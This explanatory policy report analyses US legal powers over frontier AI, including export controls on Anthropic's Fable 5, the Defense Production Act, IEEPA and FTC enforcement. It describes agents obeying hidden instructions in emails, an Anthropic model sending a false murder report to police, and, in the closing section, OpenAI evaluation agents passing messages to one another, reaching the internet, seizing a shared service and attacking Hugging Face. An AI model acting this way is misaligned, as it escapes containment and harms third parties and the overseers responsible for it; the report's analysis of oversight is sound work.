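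The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that restricts exports to the military intelligence services of countries such as Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals, so it excluded Canadians as well as Russians. It also did not explain how the models helped military intelligence, an omission criticised in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

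The other ground was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". This section suits a frontier model better. But Congress meant it for technologies that agencies have identified through a process with public comment, and there is no public sign that officials had held such a process for Fable 5.

#### The control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also put some model weights on the control list. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any foreign country. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and partners and refused the rest, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Because the threshold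 depended on the amount of computation used in training, a developer could not have escaped the control by showing in a test that its model was harmless.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. BIS did not formally rescind it until it released a new rule on 16 November 2026. The weights control was therefore still formally in force when officials restricted Fable 5, but they could hardly rely on a rule they had promised not to enforce.

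#### Domestic release, remote use and published weights

An export control restricts transfers abroad or to foreigners, so it does not stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order a "global kill switch" because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. But a developer that had checked its customers' citizenship in advance could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. An export control is therefore a poor remedy for a model that is dangerous in anybody's hands.

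It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS explanation that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Under the regulations, a company can also give a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, without making a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

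The department could reply that foreign companies copy American models through distillation, training their own models on the American models' answers to huge numbers of questions. Distillation is a real concern, and Anthropic has complained about it. But the argument would treat the possibility of copying as a transfer, which BIS has declined to do with object code.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be a controlled export. The user receives the answer, so there is no doubt about release. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking the whole model, officials would need to show that the developer's safeguards could not prevent those answers.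 CAISI runs tests of this kind, and their results could matter in court under this argument.

Export law most naturally covers model weights, since a foreigner who has the weights has the model. But BIS generally does not control software that anyone may freely obtain and share, such as published weights. A developer that fears an export control on its closed model could therefore avoid the control by posting the weights online, where every foreign government could download them.

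BIS could narrow this exception. In 2020 it kept control of computer files for 3D-printing firearms even when someone posts them on the internet. A similar rule for model weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because the government required an export licence before he could publish encryption source code. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided. Developers would cite the case, but it left no binding precedent.

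#### Remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule deals with remote use of chips, not of models. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology.

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, or in Macau. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later takes on such a customer. Systems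 that only recommend products or content are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments.

The rule takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that publication was scheduled for 19 November.

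WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the power to impose all of these restrictions. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Companies can ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the existing one was enough. BIS, however, now maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that interpretation.

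Even if the chip rule survives in court, it will not settle the argument over Fable 5. The rule lets BIS regulate how owners use chips that American companies exported, but a foreigner using an American chatbot running in Virginia has no exported chip. The licence requirement also does not depend on what a model can do, so a data centre needs the same licence whether its Chinese customer is training a translation system or a hacking agent.

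### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get military supplies ahead of other customers. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026) calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*. Three parts of the Act remain in force. Title I allows the President to put government contracts first and, at least on paper, to allocate materials and services. Title III funds subsidies and loans. Title VII includes the survey power, section 705, which lets officials demand information from companies.

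BIS normally uses section 705 to study an industry's suppliers. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to LawAI. The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order went much further, because it was continual and covered the security of model weights as well as training and safety tests. The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by late January 2024.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned to train a model above the order's computing threshold within the next six months. BIS could then have sent questions, including about tests of the model's hacking and weapons abilities, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After Trump rescinded the order, the department never finalized the regulation.

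The proposal would have sent test results to an agency that can issue binding orders, which no current federal arrangement does. If a developer had reported that its model could break into power grids, BIS could have considered an export control. Section 705 by itself only lets BIS collect information. The penalty for willfully refusing to answer is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and a large company would care only about the risk of prison for its executives.

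#### The dispute over the survey power

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction. A LawAI analysis found this argument legally dubious, and it is a weak objection to a survey, since answering questions does not restrict what a company may sell. A stronger objection is that AI developers would have had to keep reporting indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. President George H.W. Bush had warned in 1992 that even ordinary peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

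Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the President cannot use the Act to make developers hand over a model for government tests. They read Title VII as a collection of administrative provisions through which Congress did not mean to grant such a large power. Their argument is more convincing for the model itself than for the results of tests a developer has already run, because those results are business records, which investigators often demand. The government might reply that section 705 also allows inspection of a company's property, but a court would probably hesitate to treat a compulsory evaluation programme as an inspection.

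Title I could in theory directly affect AI development. LawAI imagines officials reserving scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or ordering other developers to prioritize different work. It calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and considers it unlikely. The government has not used its power to allocate materials since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used its priority power to get more masks and ventilators made.

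Officials might also use Title I to obtain a model with fewer safeguards. The Act came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of Claude (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). A priority order would have been one way to make the company drop its restrictions.

#### Whether the Act is still in force

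Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, so at least that part of the Act is in force. It allows the President to approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to help munitions makers deal with shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. If the President approved, AI developers could use the same protection to agree on safety standards or a slower pace of development. That would address the antitrust concern about the meetings planned under the White House Accord.

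The survey power in section 705 expires unless Congress renews it. Its last long extension ran to September 2025, so the munitions agreement does not prove that the power is still available. Officials appear to be using it. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America listed a planned BIS and Pentagon survey of about 500 manufacturers under the Act. That listing is weak evidence that the power is still in force, and a developer that received a demand for test results would have good reason to check whether Congress had renewed it.

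### Technology from foreign adversaries

The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology inside the United States. Trump gave it this power in Executive Order 13873, signed in May 2019. The department must find that the technology comes from a person or company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China, Russia or Iran, and that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. It can then ban transactions in the technology or allow them on conditions.

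In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and later from updating it. In January 2025 it completed a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Both measures apply to private business, unlike the purchasing orders against DeepSeek.

No CAISI finding is publicly known to have led to a restriction under the 2019 order. One could, because CAISI and BIS, which runs this programme, are both part of the Commerce Department. If CAISI found a backdoor in a Chinese model that made agents send their users' passwords to a server in China, it could pass the finding to BIS. BIS would then consult other departments and send the developer an initial decision. The developer would have 30 days to respond before the Commerce Department made a final decision. If that decision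 was a ban, an American hospital or bank would have to obey it.

The evidence would need to show a risk connected with the foreign country. A backdoor would clearly show this. CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were easy to hijack is less clear evidence, since any attacker could exploit the weakness. Officials could argue, however, that a developer under Chinese law might leave it unfixed or help the state use it. A high score on a hacking test would be even weaker evidence, because it shows what users could do with the model, not that the model endangers them. The rules would not cover an American model with the same hijacking weakness.

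Open weights would be hard to ban. The department could block DeepSeek's phone app, because the app depends on the company's servers. But an American company can download the weights and run them on its own computers without dealing with DeepSeek again. The 2019 order covers the use of foreign technology as well as its purchase, so officials could try to forbid companies from running the weights. They would then have to find the copies and persuade a court that the weights were not protected information.

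### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

That last argument comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal authority for the 2019 order. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then investigate, freeze or forbid transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury uses the Act for most economic sanctions.

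IEEPA already affects AI companies. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from making many investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with hacking, but did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia also cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes. A ban on giving a named Russian company access to an American model would therefore be a fairly ordinary use of IEEPA.

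#### The exception for informational materials

Congress added an exception in 1988 that stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and photographs. It later extended the exception to materials in any format.

Trump first tried to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, in August 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), citing the danger that China could obtain Americans' data. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions that autumn, partly because IEEPA has an exception for informational materials, including the videos TikTok's users exchange. Congress passed a separate law against the app in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

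An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made this argument when it sued over the Fable 5 restrictions. The government could plausibly reply that Treasury regulations generally limit the exception to materials that already exist when the transaction takes place, and a chatbot generates its answer only after the customer asks. Published weights already exist, so the exception might protect them better than it protects a chatbot's answers. However, weights resemble software more than they resemble a book or film, and no court seems to have decided the question.

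#### Domestic releases

A model release by an American developer to American customers would usually lack the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. Officials might point to foreign shareholders, whom most large listed companies have, but that reading would extend emergency powers to much of the American economy. The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding six to three that the President's power to "regulate" imports did not include tariffs. An emergency power to license domestic software would be at least as hard to find in the Act's text.

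### Whether these powers amount to an emergency brake

The speed of the Fable 5 suspension supports the view that the government already has a way to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took both models offline within hours. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses.

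The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that the order worked as a release control and objects to it for that reason. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the institute calls the order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. A statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lends some support to that description. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, he said it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

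Opponents answer that a power may be unlawful even if it works for 18 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that export rules were meant for AI models. It quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think rules for "discrete transfers of static information" are a poor fit for systems that produce endless new answers. Cato also asks why, if hacking abilities were the danger, officials left alone other companies' models with similar abilities.

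#### Prospects in court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded both the export statute and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so the company probably had little left to seek from the court.

A future challenger would have a harder case than the doubts about "release" suggest. Because the Administrative Procedure Act is mostly unavailable, the challenger would have to show that officials had clearly exceeded their statutory power or violated the Constitution, not just that they had given poor reasons. Selective treatment might help with a constitutional claim. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge who blocked one of Anthropic's two supply-chain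 designations called the government's supporting record "slim". But the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, and judges might likewise defer to the Commerce Department over a hacking threat.

Export controls can therefore work as an emergency brake for the first few weeks. A company that receives an export letter faces criminal penalties if it disobeys, so it will usually comply before a court can rule. The controls are most effective against a closed model with many foreign users. They would do little about published weights, a developer that can separate its American customers from its foreign ones, or a dangerous model that American staff use only inside the company. The legal objections become more serious the longer a restriction lasts, and would be most serious if officials tried to review every major release this way.

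The export statute does not require officials to use the power consistently. They could ignore a bad CAISI result for one model and restrict another because of a customer's complaint. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The TikTok case suggests that such a statute would be more likely than an emergency order to survive a court challenge, but Congress took more than three and a half years to replace the TikTok order with a law.

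## What the FTC and sector regulators can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an AI developer even when no export, foreign threat or government contract is involved. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and covers most American businesses. Sayyed (2026) notes in comments to the commission that AI products are not exempt. The FTC does not test models itself, but it can use other parties' tests as evidence.

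### Deception

A company breaks section 5 if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable people and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Two recent FTC cases relied partly on test results. Workado sold a tool that it said could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In independent tests, the tool was 53% accurate on general writing, and in 2025 the company accepted an order against unsupported claims. IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. In its December 2024 complaint, the FTC cited NIST tests in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The NIST results helped produce a binding order, but only because they contradicted the company's advertising.

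A broken safety promise could lead to the same kind of case. Suppose a developer publishes a policy that it will not release a model that fails its hacking test until outside testers have confirmed a fix. A new model fails, and the developer releases it the following week without that confirmation, to keep up with a competitor. The promise was specific, and the developer's own records would show the breach. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim matters to customers, and a hospital choosing an AI supplier may well have read the policy. The developer could reply that it wrote the policy for researchers and governments, and that ordinary users of its chatbot have never heard of it.

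A vague statement such as "safety is our highest priority" would be much harder to prove false. A developer could also withdraw its promise openly before the release. Section 5 would cover public claims about keeping the White House Accord, but it does not require a company to make any promises.

### Unfairness

The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no deception. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In 2023 the commission applied this test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid, which had not checked the system's accuracy before using it, accepted a five-year ban on using such technology for surveillance. The order did not bind the companies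 that made the software.

#### A developer that ignores a federal warning

An invented case shows how the test might apply to a developer. CAISI examines an agent that reads email and pays bills, and finds that in half of the trials it obeys instructions hidden in strangers' messages. CAISI tells the developer in January, but the developer releases the agent unchanged in February. By summer, thieves have taken an average of $300 each from 10,000 customers.

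The total loss of $3 million is a substantial injury, even though each customer lost a small amount. The developer would argue that the thieves caused the loss. A federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), after hackers stole card details from more than 600,000 of a hotel company's customers. A business can be responsible for a foreseeable crime that its carelessness made possible, and CAISI's warning would make it hard for the developer to argue that the thefts were unforeseeable.

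The customers could not reasonably have avoided their losses either, because they could not see the hidden instructions and did not know about the test. A prominent warning and a way to switch off payments would help the developer's defence, but a sentence deep in the terms of service probably would not.

The commission would then weigh the losses against the benefits. The agent may have saved its users millions of hours, but a repaired version could have given them most of that benefit. If the repair would have taken two weeks, the developer's decision gave customers two extra weeks of use at a cost of $3 million, so the FTC would probably win.

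The outcome is less certain if CAISI warns that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital. The patients suffer a serious injury that they could not have avoided, but the model did what its user asked, and most users ask for harmless things. The best precedent for the FTC is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website where people could create and send cheques, and it did not properly check that they owned the accounts. An appeals court held the company responsible for the resulting fraud, although many victims had never dealt with it. But a frontier model has far more legitimate uses than unverified cheques, so the FTC would probably have to identify a particular safeguard that could have prevented the attack at a reasonable cost.

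No law requires CAISI to tell the FTC about either warning, but the commission could demand the developer's copy. The FTC set a partial precedent in January 2024, when it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their AI partnerships. The order covered material they had given to other government bodies during inquiries on the same subject.

### Investigations, orders and money

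An FTC investigation often begins with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. In 2023 the commissioners voted to make it easier for staff to issue these demands in AI cases, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If a company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand.

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the commission can also order companies to answer questions for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. Companies can petition to limit such an order, and they risk penalties if they keep ignoring it (National Law Review, *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*, 2026). The companies in a study of personalised pricing that began in October 2026 have 45 days to answer (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, 2026), but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson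 said in June that a study usually takes about five years (MLex, 2026). He hoped to publish a report on chatbots in 2027, and had kept the number of companies small so that it would not be outdated by the time it appeared because the industry had changed.

Most cases end in a consent order, in which a company accepts conditions, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. An order can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with pictures from users it had misled.

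If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can bring an administrative case or ask a federal judge for an injunction. Section 13(b) allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. So the commission could in principle ask a judge to block a release, even though it has no power to approve models. CAISI's results for the bill-paying agent might persuade the judge. A high hacking score alone probably would not, because releasing a capable model is not in itself an unfair practice.

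The financial consequences depend mostly on whether a rule or order already applies to the company.

| What the company did | Fine | Refunds for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Broke section 5 for the first time | None | Possible, usually after a long administrative case |
| Knowingly broke an FTC rule | Up to $53,088 per violation | Possible through a court |
| Broke an existing FTC order against it | Up to $53,088 per violation | Possible as part of wider court relief |

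Legal 500's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters To 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026) gives the amount of the fine and adds that each misleading advertisement or call may count as a separate violation, so the total can be very large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012.

#### The loss of a route to refunds

The FTC used to regularly go straight to federal court for refunds. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows injunctions but not refunds. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion. Unless a company broke an FTC rule, the commission must now win an administrative case before it asks a court for refunds, and must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

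The developer of the bill-paying agent might therefore lose the case and still not have to return its customers' money, if it was careless but not dishonest. Commissioner Mark Meador has urged Congress to restore the old remedy, according to PYMNTS.

#### Slow rules and specific orders

A rule on AI agents would let the FTC seek fines and refunds for a first offence. The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in 2024, and the commission has since completed 14 cases that produced more than $80 million for consumers, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

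But Congress has made most FTC consumer-protection rules unusually difficult to write. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that when the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children in 1978, the *Washington Post* mocked it as a "great national nanny". Congress then refused to fund the agency until it reformed, according to a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. The FTC must normally show that a harmful practice is widespread and offer an informal hearing, requirements most agencies do not face. Even the impersonation rule, which had little opposition, took more than two years. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reports that the FTC has no plans for rules on AI.

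An order against one company is quicker, but it has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because the order set no clear standard for a court to enforce. An order to release only "reasonably safe" models would have the same defect. CAISI's tests could help the FTC set an enforceable standard, such as requiring the bill-paying agent to resist hidden instructions in 98% of a defined set of trials.

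### Presidential control

Congress designed the FTC as a bipartisan commission of five members, whom the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats, saying their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Ferguson and Meador now run the FTC alone, and Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety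 incidents* (2026).

A president can now replace FTC commissioners who refuse to pursue a developer he dislikes or to leave a friendly one alone. Courts give a targeted developer some protection because the FTC still needs evidence to win a contested case, but an investigation can cost the company a great deal before any judge considers whether it broke the law. Judges rarely review a decision not to sue, so courts offer almost no protection against favoritism.

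### The Rytr reversal and the accuracy statement

The FTC has changed its approach to AI since Trump returned to office. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the commission accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce large numbers of inaccurate reviews. Rytr settled, and in December an order banned it from selling any review-writing service. Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented.

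The AI Action Plan later told the FTC to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commission set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, its first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Some of Rytr's customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. But the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one, or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. The commission found that the tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft, and quoted Ferguson's warning that the theory against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

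The comparison with pencils is weak for a frontier model because a developer, unlike a pencil maker, can test what its product will do for a user, train it to refuse and monitor its use. In the Rytr order, the FTC also accepts that a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break section 5. A CAISI warning would give a developer some of that knowledge. But the present commission seems likely to insist on the difference between knowing that some unidentified user will probably commit a crime and knowing what a particular customer intends. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the commission to require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness.

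The commission has been more willing to interpret its deception power broadly. On 1 July 2026, following a December 2025 presidential order on state AI laws, it issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement warns that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a law such as Colorado's. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the commission used AI companies' own marketing to show that customers expect the best answer a model can give. A company could avoid the problem by being truthful about what its model is designed to do.

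The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the policy would have the commission judge which answers are accurate enough. EFF (2026) argued that this would violate the First Amendment, exceed the FTC's authority under section 5, and let officials pressure developers informally. The policy could also affect safety measures. A developer that secretly trained its model to give wrong answers about pathogens would be steering it away from accuracy, although openly refusing to answer would not mislead anyone. Comments closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) later listed the FTC as still processing them.

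### The inquiry into AI developers

In April 2026 FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The year before, he had said it would act on AI only after problems occurred (Smalley, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (CNA, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The commission had taken its first steps in that inquiry before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express).

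On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026). As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and given no date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

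Ferguson has suggested a legal theory in which whoever instructs a tool is responsible for what it does, and he rejects the idea that AI agents "break loose". This is consistent with his position on Rytr, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with the reviews, while the developers in the recent incidents were running the agents themselves. On Ferguson's reasoning, a developer could be liable for an attack during its own test but not for the same attack by a customer using the same model.

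The FTC would still have to prove an injury to consumers, and many of the known incidents affected companies or public bodies. One of Anthropic's models, for example, sent a false murder report to police in Philadelphia. If an agent exposed individuals' data, the commission could rely on its earlier cases about poor data security. Its request for marketing material suggests it is also looking for safety claims that the incidents contradict.

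The present inquiry may not lead to a case. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices and handling of personal data, and no public case against the company is known to have followed. The inquiry may still influence developers. Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

It could also affect outside evaluators. The official said the FTC would seek information from several organisations, including METR. METR's notes could give the commission much better evidence than a company's press releases. But a developer that expects an enforcement agency to obtain its evaluator's files has a reason to show the evaluator less.

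### Sector regulators

#### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long based decisions about software on test results. One example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 patients, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. The FDA judged these results good enough to authorise IDx-DR in 2018 for one stated purpose.

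That purpose, which the FDA calls the intended use, largely determines whether software is a medical device. If OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for diagnosing eye disease, it could become a device manufacturer. If another company built the diagnostic product on OpenAI's model, that company would normally need FDA authorisation. The FDA's quality rules generally apply to the maker of the finished device, which has to control its suppliers, and not to component makers. The agency could therefore keep a diagnostic product off the market because its underlying model was unreliable, while the developer kept selling the model for other uses.

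#### Vehicles

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving the cars' Autopilot driver-assistance system. NHTSA thought the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla sent out a software update with more warnings.

NHTSA is better placed than the FDA to act against a company that supplies a general model. Its statute covers vehicle equipment as well as vehicles, and in 2015 it imposed a $70 million penalty on Takata, which sold defective airbags to carmakers. A developer that supplied a driving model to several manufacturers might be in a similar position. But NHTSA would have to find a defect that made the vehicles unsafe, and it could then require a remedy for the cars but not for the same model used in an office.

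#### Disclosures to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act directly against the developer of a general-purpose model, because its authority depends on whether a company raises money from investors, not on how anyone uses the product. In March 2024, the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that it had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI predictions. A frontier developer that exaggerated its model's abilities or safety to investors could face similar charges, even if its shares were not publicly traded.

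Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, also has the duties of a public company. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the company's registration document named cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons among the risks of the technology. A general warning like this may mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for describing the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew that a developer had already misused it. A listed AI company that learned from CAISI of a flaw likely to delay its main product would also have to describe that risk carefully.

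The SEC protects investors, however, and disclosure is usually enough for that purpose. A developer could truthfully report that its new model was very good at hacking and release it the same day, and some investors might welcome the news.

### Internal use and harm across sectors

A model that a developer uses only internally is largely beyond these regulators' reach. For example, a laboratory might run 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to write software and design the model's successor. It would not be selling a medical device or vehicle, and it would have no customers to deceive about the model. If it also had no outside investors to mislead, the SEC would have little to examine. The law allows the FTC to act before an injury occurs, so the agency could argue that weak containment is likely to injure consumers. But it would first have to learn about the model, and then show that a system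 no consumer uses would probably injure consumers. Ferguson's preference for acting after problems occur makes such a case unlikely before an agent escapes.

Harm that crosses sectors poses a different problem because regulators mostly place duties on organisations in their own field. If a criminal used a general model to find a flaw in a hospital's connected medical devices and attacked the hospital through it, the FDA could press the device maker to repair the flaw. The Department of Health and Human Services could investigate whether the hospital had protected patients' records properly, and the hospital could face a federal penalty for poor security. Neither agency would have authority over the developer merely because its model had found the flaw.

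## The federal response to the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI used only internally led a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Federal officials knew about OpenAI's role within days, but there is no public sign that any of them ordered OpenAI to stop or change anything. The strongest federal step by early December was the FTC's demand for documents.

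### How the agents got out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them practice targets on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet, and it switched off some of the usual safeguards. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research prototype it never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a hacking evaluation, which they allowed to continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company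 missed several signs and failed to act on them.

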